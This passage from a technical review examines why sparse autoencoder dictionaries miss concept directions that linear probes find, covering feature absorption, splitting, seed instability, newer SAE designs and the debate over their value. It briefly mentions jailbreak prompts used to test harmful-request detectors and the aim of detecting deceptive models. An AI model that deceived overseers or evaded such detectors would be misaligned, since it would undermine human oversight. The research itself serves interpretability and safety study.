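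Poor reconstruction can't explain these gaps, because the last-layer dictionary accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the activations. The probe's score of 0.925 also shows that the activations contained information about the error.

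## Why a dictionary can miss a direction that a probe finds

Gaps like those in the neutrino dictionary can occur because the concept is rare in the dictionary's training text or because the text is of the wrong kind. They can also occur when the concept is common and the text suits it, because the training loss does not reward having one latent per concept.

### Feature absorption

Spelling makes a good test because it is clear which words start with a given letter. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B worked examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation at the word to be spelled. They trained a logistic probe for each letter and looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries from Google DeepMind. For each probe, one latent or at most a couple had a far higher cosine similarity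 with it than the rest, so by that measure the dictionaries had found the letter directions. But the matching latents classified words less well than the probes in every dictionary. In the sparsest dictionaries they tended to be precise but miss many words, while in the least sparse ones they caught more words but also fired on words that start with other letters.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 fires on words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the rebuilt activation.

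Setting latent 1085 to zero hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. When the team removed the probe's S direction from the latent's decoder vector beforehand, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model uses the S direction to spell "short", and the dictionary has moved that direction into a latent for one word. Chanin and colleagues called this "feature absorption".

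The sparsity penalty rewards absorption whenever one feature implies another. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. An ordinary S word gives the activation $f_1$, and "short" gives $f_1 + f_2$. Now take two latents with encoder rows $e_1, e_2$ and decoder vectors $d_1, d_2$, and let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption:

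$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

On "short", the first latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the second at 1, so the rebuilt activation is

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exactly right for every $\delta$. The expected sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ times

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the share of activations with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with $f_1$ alone. The penalty falls as $\delta$ rises while the rebuilding error stays at zero, so training favours $\delta = 1$, where the S latent is silent on "short".

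If 25% of activations have the S feature and 5% have both S and "short", full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30λ to 0.25λ. In the proof, the decoder vector $d_2$ can be longer than one. If decoder vectors must have length one, as is usual, the merged latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty falls only to 0.27λ. In a toy experiment with these frequencies, an SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE showed absorption, consistent with the proof, but still recovered the other two features perfectly.

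The S latent's decoder direction $d_1$ equals $f_1$ at any level of absorption, so its cosine with the true direction is always 1 and can't reveal absorption. The encoder row does change, and Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between encoder and decoder could help detect absorption. Other things can also cause a mismatch, such as feature hedging, a complementary failure that *HiPACE* (2026) describes.

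Absorption can occur without a strict hierarchy. In another toy run, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Outside spelling, most concepts overlap in this looser way, so general latents may more often fire weakly than not fire at all.

Chanin and colleagues also measured how often absorption happens. They counted a word if the probe classified it correctly, no letter latent fired, and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling when they intervened on it. That latent also needed a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones. The cosine condition is weak, since about one random vector in nine would pass it in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so the measure depends mostly on the intervention.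 It probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the letter latent fires weakly.

A latent may also become inactive because of context. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put adjectives in front of nouns and checked which latents stayed active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should stay active. They did in toy dictionaries, but some became inactive in dictionaries for real models. This is unavoidable in TopK dictionaries, because only a fixed number of latents can be active and each new one displaces another. In other designs, the model may be part of the cause, since its activation on "shovel" changes when "yellow" comes before it.

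### Splitting and dictionary size

In absorption, a general latent remains but fails to fire on some examples of its concept. In feature splitting, narrower latents replace the general one. For example, one Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and some tasks may call for the distinction. The dictionary would still score lower on a test that allows only one latent per concept.

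The penalty can also fuse unrelated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, while a larger dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, can describe it with one. If all combinations are equally common, the best latent for "blue" in the larger dictionary fires only on blue shapes but misses two thirds of them, which gives an F1 of 0.5.

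To see what extra latents contribute, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary (a cosine below 0.7) tended to improve reconstruction because they added information it had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Most latents that did have a close counterpart made reconstruction worse when added, because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already had. Replacing their counterparts with them generally let the dictionary describe the same information with fewer active latents.

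To test whether the latents of a large dictionary could be broken into parts, the team then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four for each decoder vector. A latent for Albert Einstein broke into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, "German" and words starting with a capital E. The last of these is what absorption would produce. A latent for the Android operating system broke into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size.

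GPT-4o mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts and picked out that latent from five options in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so much of what the large dictionary learned doesn't reduce to these parts.

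Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units, because small dictionaries miss some features and large ones contain latents that can be broken down further. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. If they are right, a larger dictionary won't necessarily have higher recall on a list of labelled concepts, because it may add a latent for a rare concept while splitting the latent for a broad one.

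### Rotating the basis

A third mechanism doesn't depend on any hierarchy among the features. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, set out a short proof that good reconstruction doesn't determine what the individual latents mean. It concerns a linear autoencoder, which is simpler than an SAE. The decoder $W$ has $k$ perpendicular columns of length one, the code for an activation $h$ is $z = W^\top h$, and the rebuilt activation is $Wz$. Let $Q$ be any rotation of the $k$ coordinates, so that $QQ^\top = I$, and replace the decoder with $W' = WQ$. The rebuilt activation is unchanged:

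$$W'W'^\top h = WQQ^\top W^\top h = WW^\top h$$

The code becomes $z' = Q^\top z$. A probe with weights $a$ on the old code has an exact equivalent with weights $a' = Q^\top a$ on the new one:

$$a' \cdot z' = a^\top Q Q^\top z = a \cdot z$$

So neither the reconstruction error nor a probe on the full code can distinguish the two dictionaries, but their latents may mean different things. Suppose the old code is $(s, n)$, where $s$ is the strength of the labelled concept and $n$ is something unrelated that varies equally. After a rotation of 45 degrees the two entries are

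$$z'_1 = \frac{s + n}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{n - s}{\sqrt 2}$$

Each entry's correlation with $s$ is now only 0.71 in absolute value, and each decoder vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept's direction. A probe can still recover $s$ exactly from the difference between the two entries.

Sparsity removes much of this freedom. If $s$ and $n$ are never active together, the old code describes the concept with one entry of strength $s$. The rotated code needs two entries with a total strength of $1.41s$, and one of them would have to be negative, which a standard latent can't be. The old code therefore has the lower sparsity penalty. But if $s$ and $n$ always appear together at equal strength, the rotated code has the lower penalty, because it needs one latent for the pair instead of two. The penalty favors different bases depending on which features appear together in the training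 text, and the favored basis may not be the one the model uses.

Sparsity also does little to determine which directions an SAE learns when many features are crowded into a few dimensions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different random starting points all recovered the other 80 nearly perfectly. The latents for the 20 crowded features reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true directions poorly. A few latents anywhere in the plane can reconstruct any point in it, so the data hardly favour one set over another.

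Even without such crowding, sparsity may not be enough to align latents with features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) finds less alignment between latents and planted features than earlier toy studies found. It suggests that denser data, a basic SAE design and a strict cosine threshold of 0.95 may explain the difference.

Gupte and colleagues wanted to explain an experiment in which they trained Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on text written by the previous round's model. Then they adapted the original dictionaries to each new model. Reconstruction largely recovered in both models. In Pythia, probes on the full code also recovered, but probes on the best one, two or five latents stayed worse than in a control model trained on real text. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind. The Pythia result fits the proof, but other changes could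 also spread a concept over more latents, and the team says the proof shows only that this can happen.

### Different random seeds

If the loss leaves the choice of latents partly open, dictionaries that differ only in their random starting values should learn partly different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M with the same text in the same order. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run.

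Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865). Its cosine similarity with its counterpart in the other dictionary was 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the larger test, with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared SAE designs:

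| SAE design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Within TopK, allowing more active latents made the dictionary less stable, consistent with the rotation argument. The basic ReLU dictionary was far more stable than TopK at a similar number of active latents, but it reconstructed less well. One likely reason for the difference in stability is that TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it treats two arrangements with the same count equally, whereas the ReLU penalty is lower for the one with less total strength.

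The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, contributed little to reconstruction, and more often responded to fragments of words. As a group they covered a similar region of activation space in every run, which suggests that each run divides the same region differently. By one measure, that region spans about 60% of the dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents.

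In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in a small Pythia model with 512 dimensions. About 64% of latents recurred in all three runs when 64 could be active at once, and 56% when 128 could, but only 3% recurred when 256 could. A code that uses half as many latents as dimensions is hardly sparse, so the loss barely favors one basis over another. Poor training probably contributed too, because nearly four fifths of the latents in the dictionaries with 256 active latents hardly ever fired.

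Lim and colleagues could also use statistics from a single run to predict which latents would recur, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was the distance between a latent's decoder vector and its neighbours. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the team had expected.

A labelled direction that is missing from one dictionary may therefore be present in the next. If half of all runs have a latent for it, the chance that four dictionaries all lack one is only 1 in 16. Yet most case studies of refusal and truth used a single dictionary per setting. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct, though. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting values, so the latent may fail to fire on "short" in every run.

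### Faults of the dictionary and faults of the label

Absorption is the clearest fault of the dictionary. Intervening on latent 1085 showed that the model uses the S direction for "short", so a dictionary whose S latent does not fire on that word misdescribes the model. Fused latents such as "blue square" are also a fault if the model handles colour and shape separately.

Splitting is harder to judge, because the model may represent uppercase and lowercase L as one feature, as two, or as one at some layers and two at others. Disagreement between seeds comes mostly from the loss, which can be equal for several different sets of latents. In that case no single dictionary is wrong, and a labelled direction may help researchers choose among them.

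In other cases a dictionary misses a labelled direction because the direction blends several features, as the truth and refusal directions may. For example, a probe for Einstein could be very accurate by combining "scientist", "German" and "famous person". A dictionary with latents for those three but none for Einstein would fail every test that compares the probe with one latent at a time.

Human categories may not match the model's. Bolik and colleagues compared sets of active latents with people's ratings of how typical an item is of its category, such as how typical a robin is of birds, and found almost no relation. Similarities between the model's word embeddings were barely related to the ratings either, so the dictionary is not the main cause of the mismatch.

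The check that Chanin and colleagues ran on latent 1085 could help to tell these cases apart. The test would take examples where the probe succeeds but the matching latent is inactive, find the latents that drive the behaviour there, and remove the labelled direction from their decoder vectors. If their effect vanishes, as it did for "short", the model uses that direction and the dictionary has spread it across other latents. If the labelled direction is an equal blend of two perpendicular features, removing it from a latent for one of them leaves half of that latent's component along its own feature, so much of the effect should remain.

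### What newer designs have fixed

The Matryoshka SAE is the best-tested remedy for absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary with several nested sizes and add up the rebuilding errors for all of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

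For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $M$ ranged from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of $f_1 + f_2$ and its squared error is 2. If the S latent fires, the error is 1, so absorption now increases it. This discourages absorption only if the general latent is in an earlier block than the specific one. If both are in the same block, no term of the loss includes one without the other, and absorption again adds no error.

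With 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Its latents also overlapped less, which suggests fewer fused features. Its scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often fell. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues argue that absorption and splitting come from short-sighted training objectives and are not a basic limit of the method.

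*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to sparsity objectives that treat each activation separately, and reports less of both with a penalty that makes latents behave consistently across a batch. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduces absorption by disrupting word co-occurrence patterns in the training text. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns the hierarchy of features as part of the dictionary.

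The evidence for these gains is narrow, since the standard measure of absorption covers only first letters. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether their dictionary finds the refusal or truth direction. In tests with planted features, Matryoshka dictionaries still fell far short of recovering all of them. They also need adapting when the model changes. In experiments by Gupte and colleagues, they deteriorated over the rounds of training much as BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries did.

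Instability between seeds has been harder to remove without drawbacks. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, raised the share of stable latents in GPT-2 from 52% to 72%, but it explained less of the variance (87.6% against 89.2%). Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and trained briefly from there. This dictionary reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary one and had few unstable latents. But the selection favours latents that fire often, so it may discard those a researcher would need to find a rare behaviour.

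## What rediscovery can and cannot show

Better designs may help dictionaries recover a larger share of labelled directions, but researchers disagree about how much such recovery matters. Some see it as a reason to trust the unfamiliar latents in the same dictionary. Others note that the labelled method had already found the direction with less work. Still others think the comparison tests dictionaries on a task they are not meant for.

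### Rediscovery as a positive control

Chemists check a new test by running it on a sample known to contain the substance it should detect, called a positive control. If the test misses the substance, its negative results on other samples can't be trusted, but finding it doesn't show that the test is reliable.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the idea to image models. They withhold known concepts from a dictionary's training, count how many it recovers, and take a good score as a sign that the same procedure could find unknown structure. They call this "controlled rediscovery", and they need it because a new finding can't be checked against known concepts.

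Researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on activations from DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They then looked for latents that matched classes such as "person" and "toilet" in ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. A class counted as covered if some latent had an average precision of at least 0.3 for it, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the image patches. A basic SAE covered far more of the classes (26%) than PCA (8%) or k-means clustering (3%), but about three quarters of the classes had no SAE latent that met even this loose standard.

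A Matryoshka version covered 41% of the classes but left 59% of the variance in activations on the training images unexplained, against 17% for the basic SAE, partly because it had far fewer latents active at a time. A dictionary can therefore cover more of a list of known concepts while losing more of the other information in the activations, including concepts nobody thought to list. The team also used ADE20K's training labels to choose which dictionaries to report, which favours those that suit the list.

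Beattie and colleagues describe rediscovery as a prerequisite for finding something new, which they leave to future work.

A chemist would also run the test on a sample without the substance. Similarly, in 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of places it searched. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) found a similar artefact in BERT, a language model from Google, after setting its weights at random. A simple probe on its activations still predicted the sentiment of 300 film reviews better than chance.

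A clear description of an unfamiliar SAE latent is weak evidence that the latent represents something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that in many settings, SAEs trained on random-weight versions of the Pythia models got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe latents whose encoder directions were fixed at random values, and about 30% of the descriptions predicted the latent's activity with more than 70% accuracy.

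Rediscovering a known direction is a positive control that supports the procedure as a whole, but individual latents can still be misleading. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that latents thought to represent reasoning can instead respond to simpler patterns that tend to occur alongside it. Recovering the refusal direction in the same dictionary would not have exposed that mistake. Rediscovery is a reason to examine the unfamiliar latents, but each one still needs its own test.

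### The cheaper method

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a post that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether the technique was useful for tasks that mattered outside SAE research. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help detect a deceptive model, they should already make something easier now.

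The team tested the detection of harmful requests. The test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts and included new jailbreaks (wordings meant to keep a model from refusing). A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the test prompts, and the best single latent did much worse. The team had expected a probe on a few latents to do well here, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental features of the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

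In explaining its decision, the team also cited the AxBench steering results, Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison on 113 datasets, a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and defects such as absorption. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, but they did not call SAEs useless.

Subhash and Josh, who helped lead the 113-dataset comparison, write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that several results at first favoured SAEs, but the advantage disappeared each time they built a stronger baseline. They had hoped SAEs would win. They still think the strongest argument for SAEs is that they help spot flaws in datasets. Ordinary probes could find the same flaws, but finding them was considerably easier with SAE latents already described on a public website. They also suspect that their probe-based method would miss a flaw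 that was only the second or third most relevant pattern in the data.

One reader of their post thought that even an ideal dictionary, with every latent exactly aligned with one of the model's features, might still lose. The evaluation used one layer for every task, and some concepts may have no direction there. A concept such as whether one sentence follows from another may also combine more features than a probe on a few latents can use. The person who replied conceded that the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for unsupervised discovery, but added that SAEs are less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts instead of the ones people want.

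A commenter on the DeepMind post makes the same point with an invented concept. Suppose the model represents "schmarmful" intent, which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as people label it. A faithful dictionary would contain schmarmful intent but not harmful intent, and a probe trained on people's labels would beat it at predicting those labels. The commenter suggested testing whether the dictionary has the model's own concept by predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of human labels.

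Sam Marks, who had earlier studied truth directions with Tegmark, raised a related objection in an exchange on X. He thought that even a perfect dictionary might not give better sparse probes, and that the experiment therefore tested the value of interpretability more than the quality of SAEs. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a large gap "implies failure to find the right concepts". The cause could be that harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model, or that the SAEs were poor.

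Using a labelled method makes sense under either explanation for a team that wants a detector. But the two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the dictionary, and the experiment can't distinguish them. A labelled method's lower cost is a good reason to use it, but it is little evidence of what the dictionary contains.

### Concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* that the comparison with labelled methods is largely irrelevant, because the negative results come from tasks such as steering, where someone supplies the concept. The results they regard as positive come from tasks where the goal is to find the concept.

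To answer the question about headlines and clicks, for example, researchers train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines (vectors that represent whole texts), select the latents that predict the number of clicks, and ask a language model to describe them. They use the descriptions as hypotheses. This method gave more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, using topic models, or counting short phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

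In another example, a model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Using a close relative of the SAE, researchers found active features for words rhyming with "it" and for "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. A researcher with a labelled "rabbit" direction could have found this too, but only after guessing that the concept was relevant at that point.

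A latent can also be useful for discovery despite errors that would make it a bad detector. If a latent leads researchers to hypothesize that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label headlines for protests and test the hypothesis without the latent. The test still works if the latent misses half of the protest headlines.

DeepMind's own project gives some support to this view. While looking for latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues found one for question marks, which they had not set out to study. It separated the prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this flaw in the data also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs.

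Nanda agreed that finding unanticipated concepts "remains promising", but called this a weaker claim than the early hopes for SAEs, which included a crisp and complete decomposition of a model's activations. It is also unclear whether SAEs beat other ways of generating hypotheses. One commenter pointed to methods that work without access to a model's activations, and to the large amount of resources needed to train a dictionary first.

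Peng and colleagues consider two objections to their argument. Someone who thinks the important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts has no reason to become more interested in SAEs because of it. Others may find the division between known and unknown concepts too sharp, since SAEs could still become useful for known concepts.

Marks describes a case that fits neither side well, in which people can name a concept but have no data that isolates it. For instance, it's hard to collect examples that distinguish a model giving the answer it believes from one giving the answer it thinks a person believes. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like this one. In earlier work, he and others had removed the influence of gender from a classifier of professions by choosing latents to delete, without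 using any gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

Rediscovery is relevant to Marks's case only if researchers can find the latent from its description, because they have no labels to search with. It also matters to Peng's position, though less directly. A dictionary that misses most features can still give researchers one good hypothesis, but it can't assure them that they have overlooked nothing important when auditing a model.

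### From known features to unknown ones

Labelled features are probably mostly common ones, which dictionaries also recover best. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for features that vary independently enough of one another. Rank the features by how often they occur, and let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature $i$. A well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents recovers the feature whenever

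$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the sum covers all features too rare to rank among the top $m$, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and rarer features pass the test. The guarantee grows slowly. If the frequency of the $i$th feature falls as $1/i^2$, the dictionary has to be four times as large to guarantee twice as many features, although simulated dictionaries recovered far more than the guarantee.

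They tested the theory on two large embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary, and more frequent latents were more likely to persist. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. On word beginnings, cities and biological species, the two largest dictionaries had the best average recovery for both broad and narrow categories.

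These results support the positive control, because they suggest that dictionaries converge on something stable and that larger ones add to it. But embeddings represent whole texts, so the results may not apply to the token-by-token activations in the refusal and truth studies. Because of the link to frequency, recall on a list of common concepts will also overstate recall in general.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a dictionary finds 90% of common features and 10% of rare ones. If nine tenths of the labelled features are common, the measured recall is

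$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If only a tenth of the model's features are common, the dictionary's true recall is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

Lists of labelled directions are also selective. Researchers find these directions by computing a difference of means or training a linear probe, and they tend to publish the ones that classify or steer well. A concept that the model stores along a curve, or in a combination that no single direction captures, would rarely reach the list. SAEs also represent features as single directions, so they are likely to have trouble with the same concepts.

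Errors in the labels have the opposite effect and can make recall look too low, because some labelled directions may not be units that the model uses. Suppose a dictionary matches 25 of 50 labelled directions, and 20 of the unmatched ones are blends, as the truth direction may be. The dictionary has then found 25 of the 30 real features, so its recall is 83% instead of 50%. A test that requires one latent per concept can also miss information that the dictionary represents in another form, as it did for the squares of the Othello board.

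Nobody has measured either bias well enough to know which is larger. The effect of frequency is easier to study, since researchers can count how often each labelled concept occurs in the dictionary's training text and report recall separately for common and rare concepts. This method doesn't help with concepts that are non-linear or that people have never named.

### Searching with the answer in hand

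Researchers found the refusal latent (25840) in the Qwen chat dictionary by comparing a labelled refusal direction with all 32,768 latents. Someone without that direction who read 200 random latents would have had a 0.6% chance of seeing that latent. The comparison showed that the latent exists, but it didn't test whether anyone would have noticed it without the labelled direction. Most rediscovery studies don't address this question.

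Some searches rely even more heavily on the known direction. For example, the study of refusal latents in Gemma and Llama used it to filter candidate latents before testing them.

Guidance also makes accidental matches more likely. Méloux and colleagues point out that when data allow many explanations, the chance of settling on a spurious one rises with the number a researcher can choose from. A researcher who has a labelled direction can choose the best match among tens of thousands of latents, then the best layer, and sometimes the best dictionary.

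AxBench provides a rough measure of how much labelled examples help in choosing latents. Latents chosen with labelled examples detected concepts far better than latents chosen by their published descriptions, even though the test favoured descriptions because its concepts came from descriptions of latents.

The butterfly experiment by Beattie and colleagues is closer to an unaided search. They trained a dictionary on image activations and ranked its latents by how well each one separated two subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies that closely resemble each other:

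$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images, and $U$ counts the pairs in which the image from the first subspecies has the higher activation. The fraction is the AUROC, so the score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The search used the names of the subspecies but no description of the wing markings that tell them apart. High-ranking latents matched markings that biologists use for identification. The researchers started with the question of how the subspecies differ and used the dictionary to find candidate answers that they could check.

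*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two approaches because it used labels to choose among sparse autoencoder latents, without first finding a labelled direction. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about athletes, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the model got the facts right. They then looked for latents that fired on one group and not the other across all four kinds of entity. One latent fires on known names such as "LeBron James", and another on unknown ones such as an invented player. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent in the 2B chat model made it refuse almost every question about unfamiliar names, and also decline a question about LeBron James.

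This is a real contribution from the dictionary, especially because the SAEs were trained on the base model, before chat training taught it this kind of refusal. But the researchers chose the concept and used labels to find the latents, and a difference of means between the same two groups of names might well have given a similar direction. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what someone would have found by reading the dictionary without that guidance.

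### When no latent turns up

Someone who suspects that a model has a certain feature may search a dictionary, find nothing, and conclude that the feature isn't there. How much the search should change their mind depends on recall. Let $p$ be the probability they gave the feature beforehand, and $r$ the dictionary's recall for features of that kind. If the dictionary never shows a latent for a feature that the model lacks, the probability after an empty search is

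$$\Pr(\text{feature} \mid \text{no latent}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{1 - p\,r}$$

With a prior of 50% and recall of 60%, this gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.3} = \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.29$$

An empty search therefore lowers the probability from 50% to about 29%, which is far from ruling the feature out. Recall would have to be about 95% to lower it to 5%. For rare features, recall may be closer to the 8% that several designs reached in the test with planted features, which would lower the probability only to 48%.

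False matches make the search even less informative. Suppose that 20% of features the model lacks would still have a latent that passes the test. An empty search would then leave a 33% probability that the model has the feature, and a successful one would raise it to 75% rather than 100%.

If two dictionaries missed features independently, two empty searches would lower the probability to 14%. But dictionaries trained on the same kind of text with the same loss tend to miss the same rare features, so the second search may add almost nothing. For a rare behaviour, it would be better if the second dictionary were trained on text where the behaviour is common.

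### Estimating how many features are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic applies to two ways of finding features. Suppose researchers have 50 labelled directions and a dictionary of 1,000 latents, and 25 of the directions have a matching latent. The dictionary found half of the labelled features. If it also found half of all the features, its 1,000 latents are half of the total:

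$$\hat N = \frac{50 \times 1000}{25} = 2000$$

On this estimate, the model has 2,000 features, and the two methods together have found 1,025 of them. These figures are invented. Even with perfect matching, a sample of 50 is small, and the usual margin of error puts the dictionary's recall between about 36% and 64% and the total number of features between roughly 1,600 and 2,800.

The calculation assumes that a feature on the labelled list is no more likely than any other to be in the dictionary. Common features break this assumption, because both people and SAEs are more likely to find them. Suppose the model has 1,600 common features and 8,400 rare ones. The dictionary finds 800 of the common ones and 200 of the rare ones, and all 50 labelled directions are for common features. About 25 would then have a match, as before, and the estimate would still be 2,000, even though the model has 10,000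 features.

More generally, let $a_i$ be the chance that people have labelled feature $i$, and $b_i$ the chance that the dictionary has found it. The estimate then comes out near

$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, b)}{\bar a\, \bar b}}$$

where $N$ is the true number and the bars mark averages. If both methods favour the same features, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. It would be right only if the two sets of chances were uncorrelated.

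Errors in matching can make the estimate too high or too low. If 300 of the latents are duplicates, fragments of split features or noise, the estimate falls to 1,400. If ten of the 25 matches are accidental, it rises to about 3,300. Nobody knows how many latents in a real dictionary stand for separate features, so the estimate is more useful for showing that a list is incomplete than for counting the missing features.

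### What a dictionary would need to reveal a gap

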